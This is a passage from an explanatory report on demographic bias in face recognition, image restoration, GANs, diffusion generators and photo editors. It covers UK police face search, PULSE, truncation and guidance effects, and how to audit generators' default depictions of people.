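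A false match in this kind of search harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the CCTV picture. The two people usually belong to the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated how often each group would be the false top candidate if the people police searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women were 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false top candidates. The figures were 7% and 27% for Asian men, and 69% and 29% for White men.

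Those estimates assume that the database has equal numbers from all six groups. White men probably make up a much larger share of the national database, so they would also make up more of the false candidates. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the candidate list more than the algorithm's own bias does. That holds for each group's share of the list, but the mix doesn't change the number of false matches per search for a Black woman.

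### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and almost the same database. Idemia's scores are on a different scale. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group.

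Testing at a threshold low enough to produce errors helps show whether the algorithm treats groups more evenly. At a threshold of 2,212, its overall FPIR was close to that of the current algorithm at 0.80.

| False matches per 1,000 searches | Current algorithm, 0.80 | Replacement, 2,212 | Replacement, 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27 | 20 | 0 |
| White | 0.4 | 15 | 0 |
| Asian | 40 | 24 | 0 |
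| Black | 55 | 24 | 0 |
| Black men | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Black women | 99 | 38 | 0 |

The replacement is much more even. Black women still had the most false matches, but the differences at this threshold were small enough to be due to chance. At a very strict threshold, where the overall TPIR was 95%, the search found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a statistically significant gap.

The perfect result at 3,500 is good evidence that the algorithm is better, but it doesn't show that the algorithm never makes mistakes. If the algorithm would falsely match 5% of Black women at this threshold, a sample of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The test also used sharp, mostly well-posed pictures and a database of 180,000 faces. In real use, blurred CCTV images will lower the scores for the right person and a database of 19 million faces will contain closer lookalikes,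 so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may disappear.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed the events from internal documents. The chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

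The dispute is mainly about whether the lost leads were any good, which the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't settle. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same was true of police pictures, most of the lost leads must have been false. But CCTV pictures are worse, so correct matches from them may score lower, and a higher threshold may remove many of them. Forces could find out by recording which candidates turned out to be the right person at each threshold.

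By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. APCC (2025), the association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces, also knew of no individual case of harm, but attributed this more to luck than to design.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that the Home Office and police had not mentioned the problem despite regular contact, and asked for urgent clarification. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO later audited five forces that use face recognition and made 107 recommendations, all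 of which the forces accepted at least in part.

### The inspection and the proposed law

Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that ministers asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. In 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" face search and to run a search before closing any investigation with a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

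Its findings in November 2026, summarised in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), were more critical. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some officers relied on possible matches without enough other checks. Forces also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposes the people in them to false matches.

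The 74% is far above the 14% that forces got with the stricter threshold, so they had probably not gone back to it. The inspectors also found that police did not always record their searches. Without those records, it is hard to trace people who became suspects because of a false match, or to learn how many leads were correct.

On 4 November 2026, the government proposed legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a legal code of practice, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and an independent watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office expects the replacement algorithm to be available to forces from 2027 and describes it as "without bias". The laboratory's results support that description only for certain thresholds and good photographs. A testing rule would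 have to specify the threshold, the size of the database and the quality of the images, because the current algorithm would also show no difference in false matches if someone tested it only at a threshold of 0.90.

### Photographs, thresholds and training data

The laboratory tested finished algorithms and did not examine the data used to train them. Its results therefore can't show directly that a shortage of Black women's faces in that data caused the false matches, but they help to rule out other causes.

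Poor photographs are unlikely to explain the gaps in this test. The testers used the same cameras and rules for every group, and Idemia's algorithm had much more even error rates across groups on the same pictures. Blur and bad light should also lower the TPIR, because they make two pictures of the same person look less alike. Yet Asian people had the highest TPIR of the three ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.90, even though they had far more false matches than White people at 0.80.

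Image quality is a bigger problem outside the laboratory. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a large share of the custody photographs taken in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face search. Poor images mainly cause missed matches, but they can also add to false matches if police respond by lowering the threshold for a match.

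The threshold determines the number of false matches, but it creates a gap between groups only if their scores already differ. The difference between Asian and White people is mostly that Asian people's scores are higher for both right and wrong matches. With a threshold of 0.85 for Asian people and 0.80 for White people, the TPIRs would be 99.2% and 98.7%, with at most two false matches per 1,000 searches in either group. No threshold in the laboratory's results works as well for Black women. At 0.85 they still had 12 false matches per 1,000 searches, and at 0.90 the search missed one in ten of those who were in the database. Their scores for right and wrong matches overlap more, as would be expected if the network had learned too few of the features that distinguish one Black woman from another.

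The best evidence that training data matters comes from NIST, the US standards institute. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on about 18 million photographs. With good-quality pictures, most algorithms produced far more false matches for West African, East African and East Asian people than for Eastern Europeans, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian people, with low false match rates for them.

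That reversal rules out the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart. Chinese developers probably trained on many more East Asian faces, which would explain it, but NIST did not have their training data and did not test the cause. The developers may also have tuned their algorithms on East Asian faces in other ways. The evidence concerns East Asian people, while most people in the British test's Asian group had South Asian backgrounds. There was no similar set of algorithms to compare for Black women.

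High overall accuracy has not removed these gaps. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the system that was most accurate in March 2025. Its false positive rate for women over 65 from West Africa was 358 times its rate for men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. The categories come from NIST's continuing tests of one-to-one matching, where the software compares two photographs instead of searching a database. The ratio compares the worst of dozens of groups with the best, so it exaggerates the typical gap, and it can be huge even when both rates are tiny. Still, it is a reason not to call an algorithm unbiased just because it made no errors on 60 Black women.

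NIST's 2019 study also found that some accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between the groups it compared. More varied training data can achieve this, but so can adjusting the scores afterwards, for example by lowering them for a face that resembles an unusually large number of people in the database. Idemia's more even results could come from either. The Home Office could ask its supplier how many people from each group were in the training data and whether the software adjusts its scores.

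## How image restorers and generators come to favour the majority

A blurred photograph can fit many different faces, so software that sharpens one has to invent the missing detail. In June 2020, someone put a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into an online tool called Face Depixelizer, which returned a sharp picture of a White man. According to Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*, the programmer Denis Malimonov had built the tool on PULSE, an algorithm from Duke University. PULSE also turned pixelated pictures of the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the actress Lucy Liu into White women. *Representing the Underrepresented* recounts how the Obama picture led to a public argument between Yann LeCun of Facebook and Timnit Gebru of Google over whether such bias comes mainly from datasets.

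### How PULSE searches for a face

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) designed *PULSE* to avoid the blur of earlier restorers. Those restorers minimised the squared error of each pixel, so their optimal output was a weighted average of all the sharp pictures that would shrink to the low-resolution input. PULSE instead searches for a single realistic face that shrinks to that input. At its most extreme setting, it enlarges a picture from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, producing 4,096 pixels for each one in the input.

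PULSE gets its faces from StyleGAN, a generator that NVIDIA trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a face. The search has four steps:

1. Pick a random latent code and generate its face.
2. Shrink the face to the size of the blurred picture and measure the difference between the two.
3. Adjust the code slightly to reduce the difference, while keeping it in the range that gives realistic faces.
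4. Repeat this 100 times, and return the face if it matches closely enough.

These steps do not check how common the resulting face is among people who could have been in the photograph. The search returns whichever matching face it reaches. A light-skinned face in shadow and a dark-skinned face in bright light can shrink to the same few pixels, so if most latent codes produce White faces, the search will often find a White face that matches those pixels.

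Menon and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias. Changing the range of allowed codes and trying many random starting points made no apparent difference. Using 100 photographs from each group, they found that the search produced a matching face for 79% of Black people, 83% of White people and 90% of Latino people. These rates don't follow the pattern of the bias. However, this test can't detect the Obama error, because a White face counts as a success if it matches the low-resolution input when shrunk. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, which generates White faces far more often than others.

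The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that he got more varied faces from the same Obama picture and StyleGAN model by using a different search with different starting points. Neither side published counts of the faces it found, so the exchange didn't settle how much of the bias came from the search.

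The researchers hadn't noticed the problem before the tool became popular. They had tested PULSE on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs in which almost 90% of the people are White, and later acknowledged that such a test set can hide bias. They also stressed that PULSE creates imaginary people and can't identify anyone. Police who sharpened a CCTV picture with it and ran a face search on the result would be searching for a person who doesn't exist.

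### What would a fair restoration be?

Jalal and colleagues proposed several definitions of fairness for restored pictures. All of them compare the group of the person in the original with the group of the person in the restored picture:

- *Representation demographic parity*: every group has the same chance of keeping its group in the restored picture.
- *Proportional representation*: each group's share of the restored pictures equals its share of the originals.
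- *Conditional proportional representation*: the shares also match among all the originals that give the same blurred picture.
- *Symmetric pairwise error*: as many members of group A become members of group B as the reverse.

Drawing at random in proportion to the data, which Jalal and colleagues call posterior sampling, meets the third definition. Suppose 30% of the animals that could have produced a certain blurred picture are cats and 70% are dogs. Posterior sampling returns a cat 30% of the time, matching the cats' share. It turns a cat into a dog in 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of cases, and a dog into a cat just as often (0.7 × 0.3). The shares match and the two error rates are equal for every blurred picture, so the same is true overall, and posterior sampling also meets the second and fourth definitions.

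The restorer in the cat and dog example doesn't meet demographic parity, because it turns 70% of the cats into dogs but only 30% of the dogs into cats. Jalal and colleagues proved that if one group is a majority and the blur makes mistakes unavoidable, no method can satisfy both demographic parity and proportional representation. Suppose a restorer gets the group right for 90% of 800 people from a majority and 90% of 200 people from a minority. It restores 180 minority members correctly and turns 80 majority members into minority members, so it returns 260 minority members instead of the original 200. With equal accuracy for both groups, the minority count would stay at 200 only if the restorer made no mistakes.

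Demographic parity also depends on the choice of groups. Suppose a restorer gets the group right for 90% of people in each of three groups, White, South Asian and East Asian, and half of its errors on each Asian group produce a face from the other. Merging the two Asian groups breaks parity, because the restorer is then right for 95% of Asian people but 90% of White people. Posterior sampling avoids this problem because, for any input, it produces each group with the probability that the person belongs to it. Jalal and colleagues proved that it is the only method with this property, called conditional proportional representation, for every possible grouping.

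The right definition depends on what the restorer is for. Proportional representation suits someone who wants a collection of restored pictures to have the same mix as the originals. It does little for a member of a small group whose picture keeps coming out wrong, though because posterior sampling is random, that person can at least run it again. With two groups, giving both equal weight before sampling equalises their error rates, but this requires choosing the groups first. None of the definitions covers picture quality, so a restorer could satisfy them all and still produce poor pictures of minorities.

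### Cats, dogs and faces

To test this, Jalal and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, on photographs of cats and dogs in different proportions. They then shrank new photographs to as little as one pixel and restored them with PULSE and with posterior sampling. The table shows how many animals came out as the wrong species when the input was 8 by 8 pixels.

| Training set | Test pictures | PULSE, cats wrong | PULSE, dogs wrong | Sampling, cats wrong | Sampling, dogs wrong |
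|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | 125 cats, 500 dogs | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |
| 50% cats | 500 cats, 500 dogs | 160 | 179 | 119 | 146 |
| 80% cats | 500 cats, 125 dogs | 1 | 123 | 71 | 94 |

In the first row, cats were 20% of the test pictures but only 5% of the pictures that PULSE returned (34 of 625). With posterior sampling, they were 18%. When cats were the majority in training, PULSE made its errors mainly on dogs instead, and when the training set was even, errors were about equally common for both animals. The training data therefore determined which animal PULSE favoured, while the search made the imbalance much worse than in the data.

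Posterior sampling was still wrong about 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs in the first row, and it made more mistakes in total than PULSE (129 compared with 111). The 80/20 example with glasses had the same trade-off, where sampling kept the minority but was less accurate than always giving the most likely answer.

The evidence on faces from the same study is weaker. In the pictures that Jalal and colleagues show, including one of Obama, posterior sampling kept people's features better than PULSE, but it used a different generator, so the search method may not be the only reason. They didn't count errors by race, but they did count errors involving glasses for posterior sampling. Of the 79 adults who wore glasses, 10 lost them, and of the 301 who didn't, 8 gained them. The two kinds of error were about equal in number, as the theory predicts, but the error rate was almost five times as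 high for people who wore glasses.

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, counted errors by race. They trained five restorers twice, once on FairFace, which has roughly equal numbers of faces from seven racial groups, and once on UnfairFace, a subset in which more than 80% of the faces are White. They then tested the restorers on 200 faces from each group, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The table gives the share of restored faces that an automatic labeller assigned to a different race from the original.

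| Restorer | Trained on UnfairFace | Trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, fairness version | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM, a fast diffusion restorer | 68% | 36% |

Balanced training data helped most with DDRM and hardly at all with posterior sampling, which already did fairly well when trained on the skewed set, UnfairFace. UnfairFace has only about 20,000 pictures, compared with 87,000 in FairFace, so some of the improvement may come from having more pictures. Restorers trained on UnfairFace also tended to remove bindis and headscarves.

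In another test, Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged the faces in each group, shrank each average to 4 by 4 pixels, which left almost no information about race, and restored it many times. Their measure of unevenness implies that when the models were trained on UnfairFace, about 97% of PULSE's faces were White, compared with 94% for DDRM and 71% for posterior sampling. PULSE and DDRM therefore produced a higher share of White faces than the training set contained.

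After training on the balanced FairFace dataset, PULSE stopped returning White faces and returned almost only Southeast Asian and Latino ones. DDRM and posterior sampling returned nearly equal shares of every group except Black people, whose faces they still rarely produced. A developer who balances the training data therefore still has to test the finished restorer. None of the five restorers passed a statistical test for exactly equal treatment, though with enough test pictures even a small difference is enough to fail.

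### Why adversarial generators drop rare faces

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates which are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more.

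With unlimited data and large enough networks, the generator's pictures would have the same mix as the training set. In practice, the generator can leave out rare kinds of picture, which is called mode collapse. It learns only from the discriminator's output and never has to reproduce any particular training picture. So it can do well by producing convincing pictures of the common kinds, unless the discriminator learns to detect that the others are missing.

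The discriminator has little chance to learn that the generator is leaving out a small group. Engineers usually train it on small batches, and if a group makes up 1% of the data, a batch of 64 real pictures has a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of containing nobody from it. Because many real batches also lack the group, its absence does little to distinguish a generated batch from a real one.

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, trained GANs of two designs, the simple DCGAN and the more advanced ProGAN, on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at American universities. They generated 150 faces with each design and asked people to judge gender and skin colour. Faces with mostly feminine features made up 20% of the real photographs but 6.7% of DCGAN's images; ProGAN didn't significantly reduce their share. Non-white faces fell from 24% of the real photographs to 11.3% with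 ProGAN and 1.3% with DCGAN.

The significance levels that Jain and colleagues report for DCGAN imply that people judged only 50 of the real photographs. The true share of non-white faces in the dataset could therefore be from about 12% to 36%. DCGAN's 1.3% is far below that range, so it almost certainly dropped many non-white faces. ProGAN's 11.3% is only just below it, and how many it dropped is much less certain.

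Jain and colleagues also trained CycleGAN, which converts one type of picture into another, to make celebrities look like engineering professors. It added glasses and smiles, but it also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine. CycleGAN started from a photograph of the person, so the problem isn't limited to generators that start from random numbers. The researchers didn't measure how often these changes happened.

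A later GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA, did much better. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained it on three sets of 12,000 faces, with 20%, 50% and 80% Black people and the rest White. Each time, the generated faces matched the racial mix of the training set within the margin of error. The same was true when they trained it on FFHQ, which they found to be 69% White and 4% Black. GANs trained on skewed data can therefore avoid mode collapse, though it remains a risk.

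Menon and colleagues quote an earlier count in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were White, close to the 69% in its training data. The counts used different racial categories, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that StyleGAN added little to the overall White share. Together with the cat and dog results, this is good evidence that Klingemann was right to suspect PULSE's search.

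### Truncation

Many people who use GANs apply a setting called truncation to get better-looking pictures. It moves each latent code towards the average code:

new code = average + γ × (original code − average)

If γ is 1, nothing changes. If it is 0.5, every code moves halfway to the average, and if it is 0, every picture shows essentially the same average face. The pictures stay sharp because the program averages codes instead of pixels, but unusual faces disappear, much as they did on Galton's plates.

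Truncation favours whichever group is in the majority. When Maluleke and colleagues set the truncation parameter γ to 0.5 for the model trained on FFHQ, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0%. For the model trained on 80% Black faces, truncation removed White faces instead.

People preferred the pictures with a γ of 0.5 to the untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons. Truncation had also changed who was in the pictures, which may explain some of that preference. When people in the same study compared real photographs, they preferred those of White people to those of Black people 55.2% of the time. A developer who chooses a truncation setting by asking people which pictures look best could therefore remove a minority from the pictures without noticing.

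### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

Most current image generators use diffusion instead of two competing networks. A diffusion network learns to estimate clean pictures from noisy ones, usually with squared error as the penalty, so its best estimate is again a weighted mean of the possible originals. Every training picture, including the rare ones, contributes to the penalty, so a diffusion model is penalised more than a GAN for leaving out a group.

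To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeats a small step many times. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, use a common version of the process. With σ for the noise level, its simplest step amounts to:

new picture = estimate + (new σ / old σ) × (current picture − estimate)

If the noise level falls from 10 to 9, the picture moves a tenth of the way towards the estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly clearer picture.

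The glasses example shows why the result is sharp even though every estimate is a mean. Here, each picture is a single number, 0 for the 80% of the training set without glasses and 1 for the 20% with glasses. The table shows how two random starting points change during an ideal process with very small steps.

| Noise level | Estimate, starting from 5 | Estimate, starting from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
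| 1 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both estimates begin near 0.2, the mean of the training set. As the noise falls, the small difference between the two pictures becomes strong evidence for or against glasses, and the estimates move apart. In this example, every starting point above about 8.6 ends at 1, which means glasses. These make up 20% of all starting points, so an ideal process gives glasses to the same share of faces as in the training set.

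In practice, the network's estimates contain errors and the program takes a limited number of steps. Either can change the share of starting points that lead to the rare form. DDRM needs only about 20 steps, and 94% of the faces it produced from nearly blank inputs were White, so a diffusion method can still be far from sampling in proportion.

### Guidance

Diffusion models often follow a prompt only loosely, so most programs use guidance to strengthen its effect. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it. The program then moves the first estimate further away from the second:

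guided estimate = estimate with prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The guidance weight *w* sets the strength of the guidance, with 0 meaning none. Some programs display 1 + *w* instead, so a setting of 7.5 can mean a *w* of 6.5. Roos and colleagues write the same guidance formula in terms of the score, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable.

Suppose 80% of the lawyers in a training set are men, but men are 50% of the people in the whole set. Let 0 stand for a man and 1 for a woman. At a very high noise level, the estimate is 0.2 for the prompt "lawyer" and 0.5 without a prompt. With a guidance weight of 1, the guided estimate is 0.2 + (0.2 − 0.5), or −0.1. This is below 0, the value for a man, so the first steps move the picture towards a man more strongly than they would without guidance if every lawyer in the data were male.

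To see the effect on the finished pictures, it helps to use an idealised version of guidance, which makes each kind of picture as common as:

(share with prompt)^(1 + *w*) / (share in whole dataset)^*w*

The program then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With a weight of 1, men get 0.8² / 0.5, or 1.28, and women get 0.2² / 0.5, or 0.08. The share of men is 1.28 / 1.36, or about 94%. If men are also 80% of the whole dataset, men get 0.8² / 0.8 and women get 0.2² / 0.2, so the share of men stays at 80%. The table also includes a dataset in which men make up a smaller share of lawyers than of other people.

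| Guidance weight | Whole dataset 50% men | Whole dataset 80% men | Whole dataset 90% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 94% | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 98% | 80% | 44% |

Guidance therefore increases stereotypical bias (the link between the prompt and a group) but not the overall shortage of a group in the data. To predict its effect on pictures of lawyers, an auditor needs to know the share of men among lawyers and the share of men in the whole dataset. The same calculation applies to suits, glasses or anything else that is more common with the prompt than without it.

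Real samplers only approximate these percentages. The example treats all pictures of men as identical, while real guidance also changes which men appear. Samplers also apply the formula separately at each noise level, which doesn't produce exactly the idealised mix. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### How sampling settings change the skew

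In a study accepted for the computer vision conference WACV 2026, Roos and colleagues tested how much the skew changes across settings when the trained network stays the same. Their main tests used two small, deliberately skewed datasets. Biased MNIST contains handwritten digits, each usually on its own background colour, such as red for 0. BFFHQ contains faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. For each setting, they measured how many of the generated pictures had the usual combination.

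The skew rose with the guidance weight in both datasets. It was lower than in the training data at low weights with few steps, and higher than in the training data at high weights. The idealised formula correctly predicts the direction of the change, but it can't alone explain a skew below that of the data. Errors from taking too few steps may explain the lower skew.

The results for BFFHQ are hard to compare with the training data because the paper gives two values for the dataset's skew. The usual combination makes up 95% of the data according to the dataset description, but 99.5% according to the caption of the chart on guidance. A model that produced the usual combination 97% of the time would have increased the skew if the first figure is right, and reduced it if the second is. The finding that the skew rose with guidance holds either way. Biased MNIST doesn't have this problem because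 the researchers set its skew for each experiment.

Roos and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate portraits of a lawyer, varying the number of steps from 6 to 250. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. They counted thousands of pictures at the low settings and 673 at the highest, so chance can't explain the difference. They didn't estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that the number of steps affects the share of men, but not that the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

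Picture quality could have affected the count, because the researchers used a vision-language model to label gender and discarded pictures without a clear face. If fewer steps made faces less distinct, the labelling model might have mislabelled more of them. However, the quality score soon levelled off as the researchers added steps, while the share of men kept rising, so poor picture quality is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

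Some samplers also add fresh noise during generation. Roos and colleagues expected this to produce more rare pictures, but on Biased MNIST, adding more noise increased the skew. They suggest that most paths lead to the common form, so a random jump will usually land on one of those. This explanation is incomplete because jumps in the two directions can cancel out. If 80 paths lead to the common form and 20 to the rare one, noise might move 8 paths each way, which leaves the shares unchanged. An ideal sampler keeps this balance however much noise it adds, so the increase must involve errors in the network's estimates or in the sampler's steps.

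The jumps also can't explain the results for lawyers. On Biased MNIST, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise, but the sampler that produced the range from 94.9% to 98.7% for lawyers added none. The effect of the step count appears to have more than one cause, so a developer can't assume that a setting that reduces the skew in one model will do so in another.

Fresh noise mattered only at intermediate noise levels, roughly between 5 and 40 on a scale that went up to 80. This fits the example with glasses, where the estimates for the two starting points were almost equal at first, moved apart in the middle and were settled by the end. The background colour of a digit covers many pixels, so the network can recognise it at a higher noise level than it could recognise a single number.

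### Editors that lighten skin

Programs that edit photographs from written instructions have a problem similar to PULSE's. They have a picture of the person but must select which features to keep. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three recent editors whose weights anyone can download: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They gave each editor 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned race or skin colour.

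Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the edited pictures had lighter skin than the original. Skin became lighter in 72% to 75% of the pictures of Indian and Black people, 54% of those of East Asian people and 44% of those of White people. The apparent race changed in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of those of White people. A general tendency to brighten portraits may explain part of the lightening, since White people's skin often became lighter too, but it wouldn't explain the much higher rates for Indian and Black people.

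Two vision-language models produced these scores. People who rated 500 of the same pictures also found a difference between racial groups, but they reported about a third as much lightening on average. The test included 12 portraits from each racial group, so the exact percentages may not hold for other photographs.

Seo and colleagues then added a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone and hair, to the instructions for FLUX.2-dev. On a five-point scale of racial change, the average score fell by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for White people. The description contained only what was already visible in the photograph, so the editor evidently had the information it needed to keep the person's appearance, but didn't give it enough weight until the instruction repeated it.

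*FLUID* (2025), which describes a method for disguising people's identity in photographs, shows similar failures in a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ. The model sometimes made minority faces look White, gave infants adult features, and simplified glasses and jewellery. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found little or no skin-tone bias in how well most editors carried out the requested change. This doesn't contradict Seo and colleagues, because an editor can add a doctor's coat correctly and lighten the person's skin in the same picture. The evaluation also measured unrequested changes, which differed between women and men for every editor on one of its two sets of celebrity photographs. Differences by age appeared in both sets.

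## Auditing what a generator shows when the prompt names no group

A picture of "a person" has to show someone of a particular age, gender and skin colour, although the prompt mentions none of them. The generator's majority default is the most common kind of person it shows when the prompt is run many times. An auditor can't identify this default from a single picture, because a picture of a White man is a reasonable response to the prompt, so they have to count how often each kind of person appears across hundreds of pictures.

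### Why the majority goes unnamed

People tend to name a characteristic only when it departs from what they expect. Linguists call the expected case unmarked and the named one marked. *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2025) uses the sociological term exnomination for treating a dominant group as the unspoken default and everyone else as an exception. Captions that say "gay wedding" but never "straight wedding" follow this pattern.

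Captions that mention race more often for minorities can make a generator's default more lopsided than its training pictures. Suppose a training set has 800 pictures of White doctors and 200 of Black doctors, and the captions mention race for 5% of the White doctors and half of the Black ones. That leaves 760 White and 100 Black doctors captioned just "doctor". White people are then 80% of all the doctors but 88% of those with the plain label, which most users type.

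In 2024, Ferreira had ChatGPT write short scenes about pastors, judges, poets and rappers without demographic details, then illustrate them with the image generator DALL-E 3. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were White men. Women appeared in the background of 29 of those 40 pictures and non-White people in nine, so counting everyone in the frame would have made the main figures seem more diverse than they were. Ferreira was the only person labelling the pictures, and 20 per occupation is a small sample.

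Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for audits of this kind. Luccioni and colleagues' *Stable Bias* covered 150 occupations and found that the images showed mostly men and White people, as Gupta and Brown (2026) recount in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. Bianchi and colleagues found that the prompt "a person stealing" produced people with dark skin, an example that Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) cite in their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. Bianchi and colleagues also asked DALL-E 2 for a disabled woman leading a meeting, and it showed a woman in a wheelchair watching someone else lead. According to Ferreira, a request for a blonde woman leading a meeting did not have this problem.

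### Designing the audit

An auditor needs several neutral prompts, because phrases that look interchangeable may produce different people. Gupta and Brown tested four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They used five wordings for each occupation, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and made 20 pictures per wording. The average standard deviation in the share of men between wordings was 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the version. Much of this variation could be chance. If 77% of a generator's pictures show men, independent samples of 20 will vary with a standard deviation of about 9 points even when the wording makes no difference.

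With 400 pictures per prompt wording, the 95% margin of error for a share near 50% is about 5 points, compared with 22 points for 20 pictures. An auditor needs at least 299 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of the output.

The auditor should use the default settings, since most people never change them, and record the model version and the date. A faster version of a model can show a different mix of people by default. *DefaultShift* (2026) compares sped-up models with a reference model on 32 occupations, using a scale on which 0 means an identical mix and 1 means no overlap. The mix of skin tones differed from the reference by 0.111 for the Turbo model but by only 0.016 for Lightning, which could be chance. The sped-up models also concentrated on particular colours for objects such as helicopters, although each picture looked plausible.

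Refusals belong in the results too, because a summary of the returned pictures describes only the prompts that the system accepts. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *IMPLICIT-Bench* that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of their requests, mostly ones about race, religion or a profession.

The auditor then has to report who or what labelled the people in the images, and have humans check a random sample of the labels. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label gender, and one of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels. This is reassuring, but a sample of 50 is also compatible with a true agreement rate of only 86%. It would be better to have several people check a few hundred pictures, as when counting a training set.

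Finally, the auditor has to choose a reference population and decide how far a generator may deviate from it. Smith and colleagues found that many audits measure the distance from a target, such as equal shares or workforce statistics, without stating what distance counts as a failure. The tolerance also determines the sample size. If the limit is 5 percentage points either way, 100 pictures per occupation can't show whether a generator near the limit passes, because the margin of error is about 10 points. Reducing the margin of error to 2.5 points takes roughly 1,500 pictures.

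Some prompts have no obvious reference population. Ferreira points out that a technology conference in Silicon Valley draws different people from one in Nairobi, so there is no correct mix for "a technology conference". Publishing the raw shares lets readers compare them with a different reference population.

### Two generators and four neutral prompts

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, February 2026) audited Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each model with default settings, which gave 3,200 pictures, and used DeepFace to label race, gender and age.

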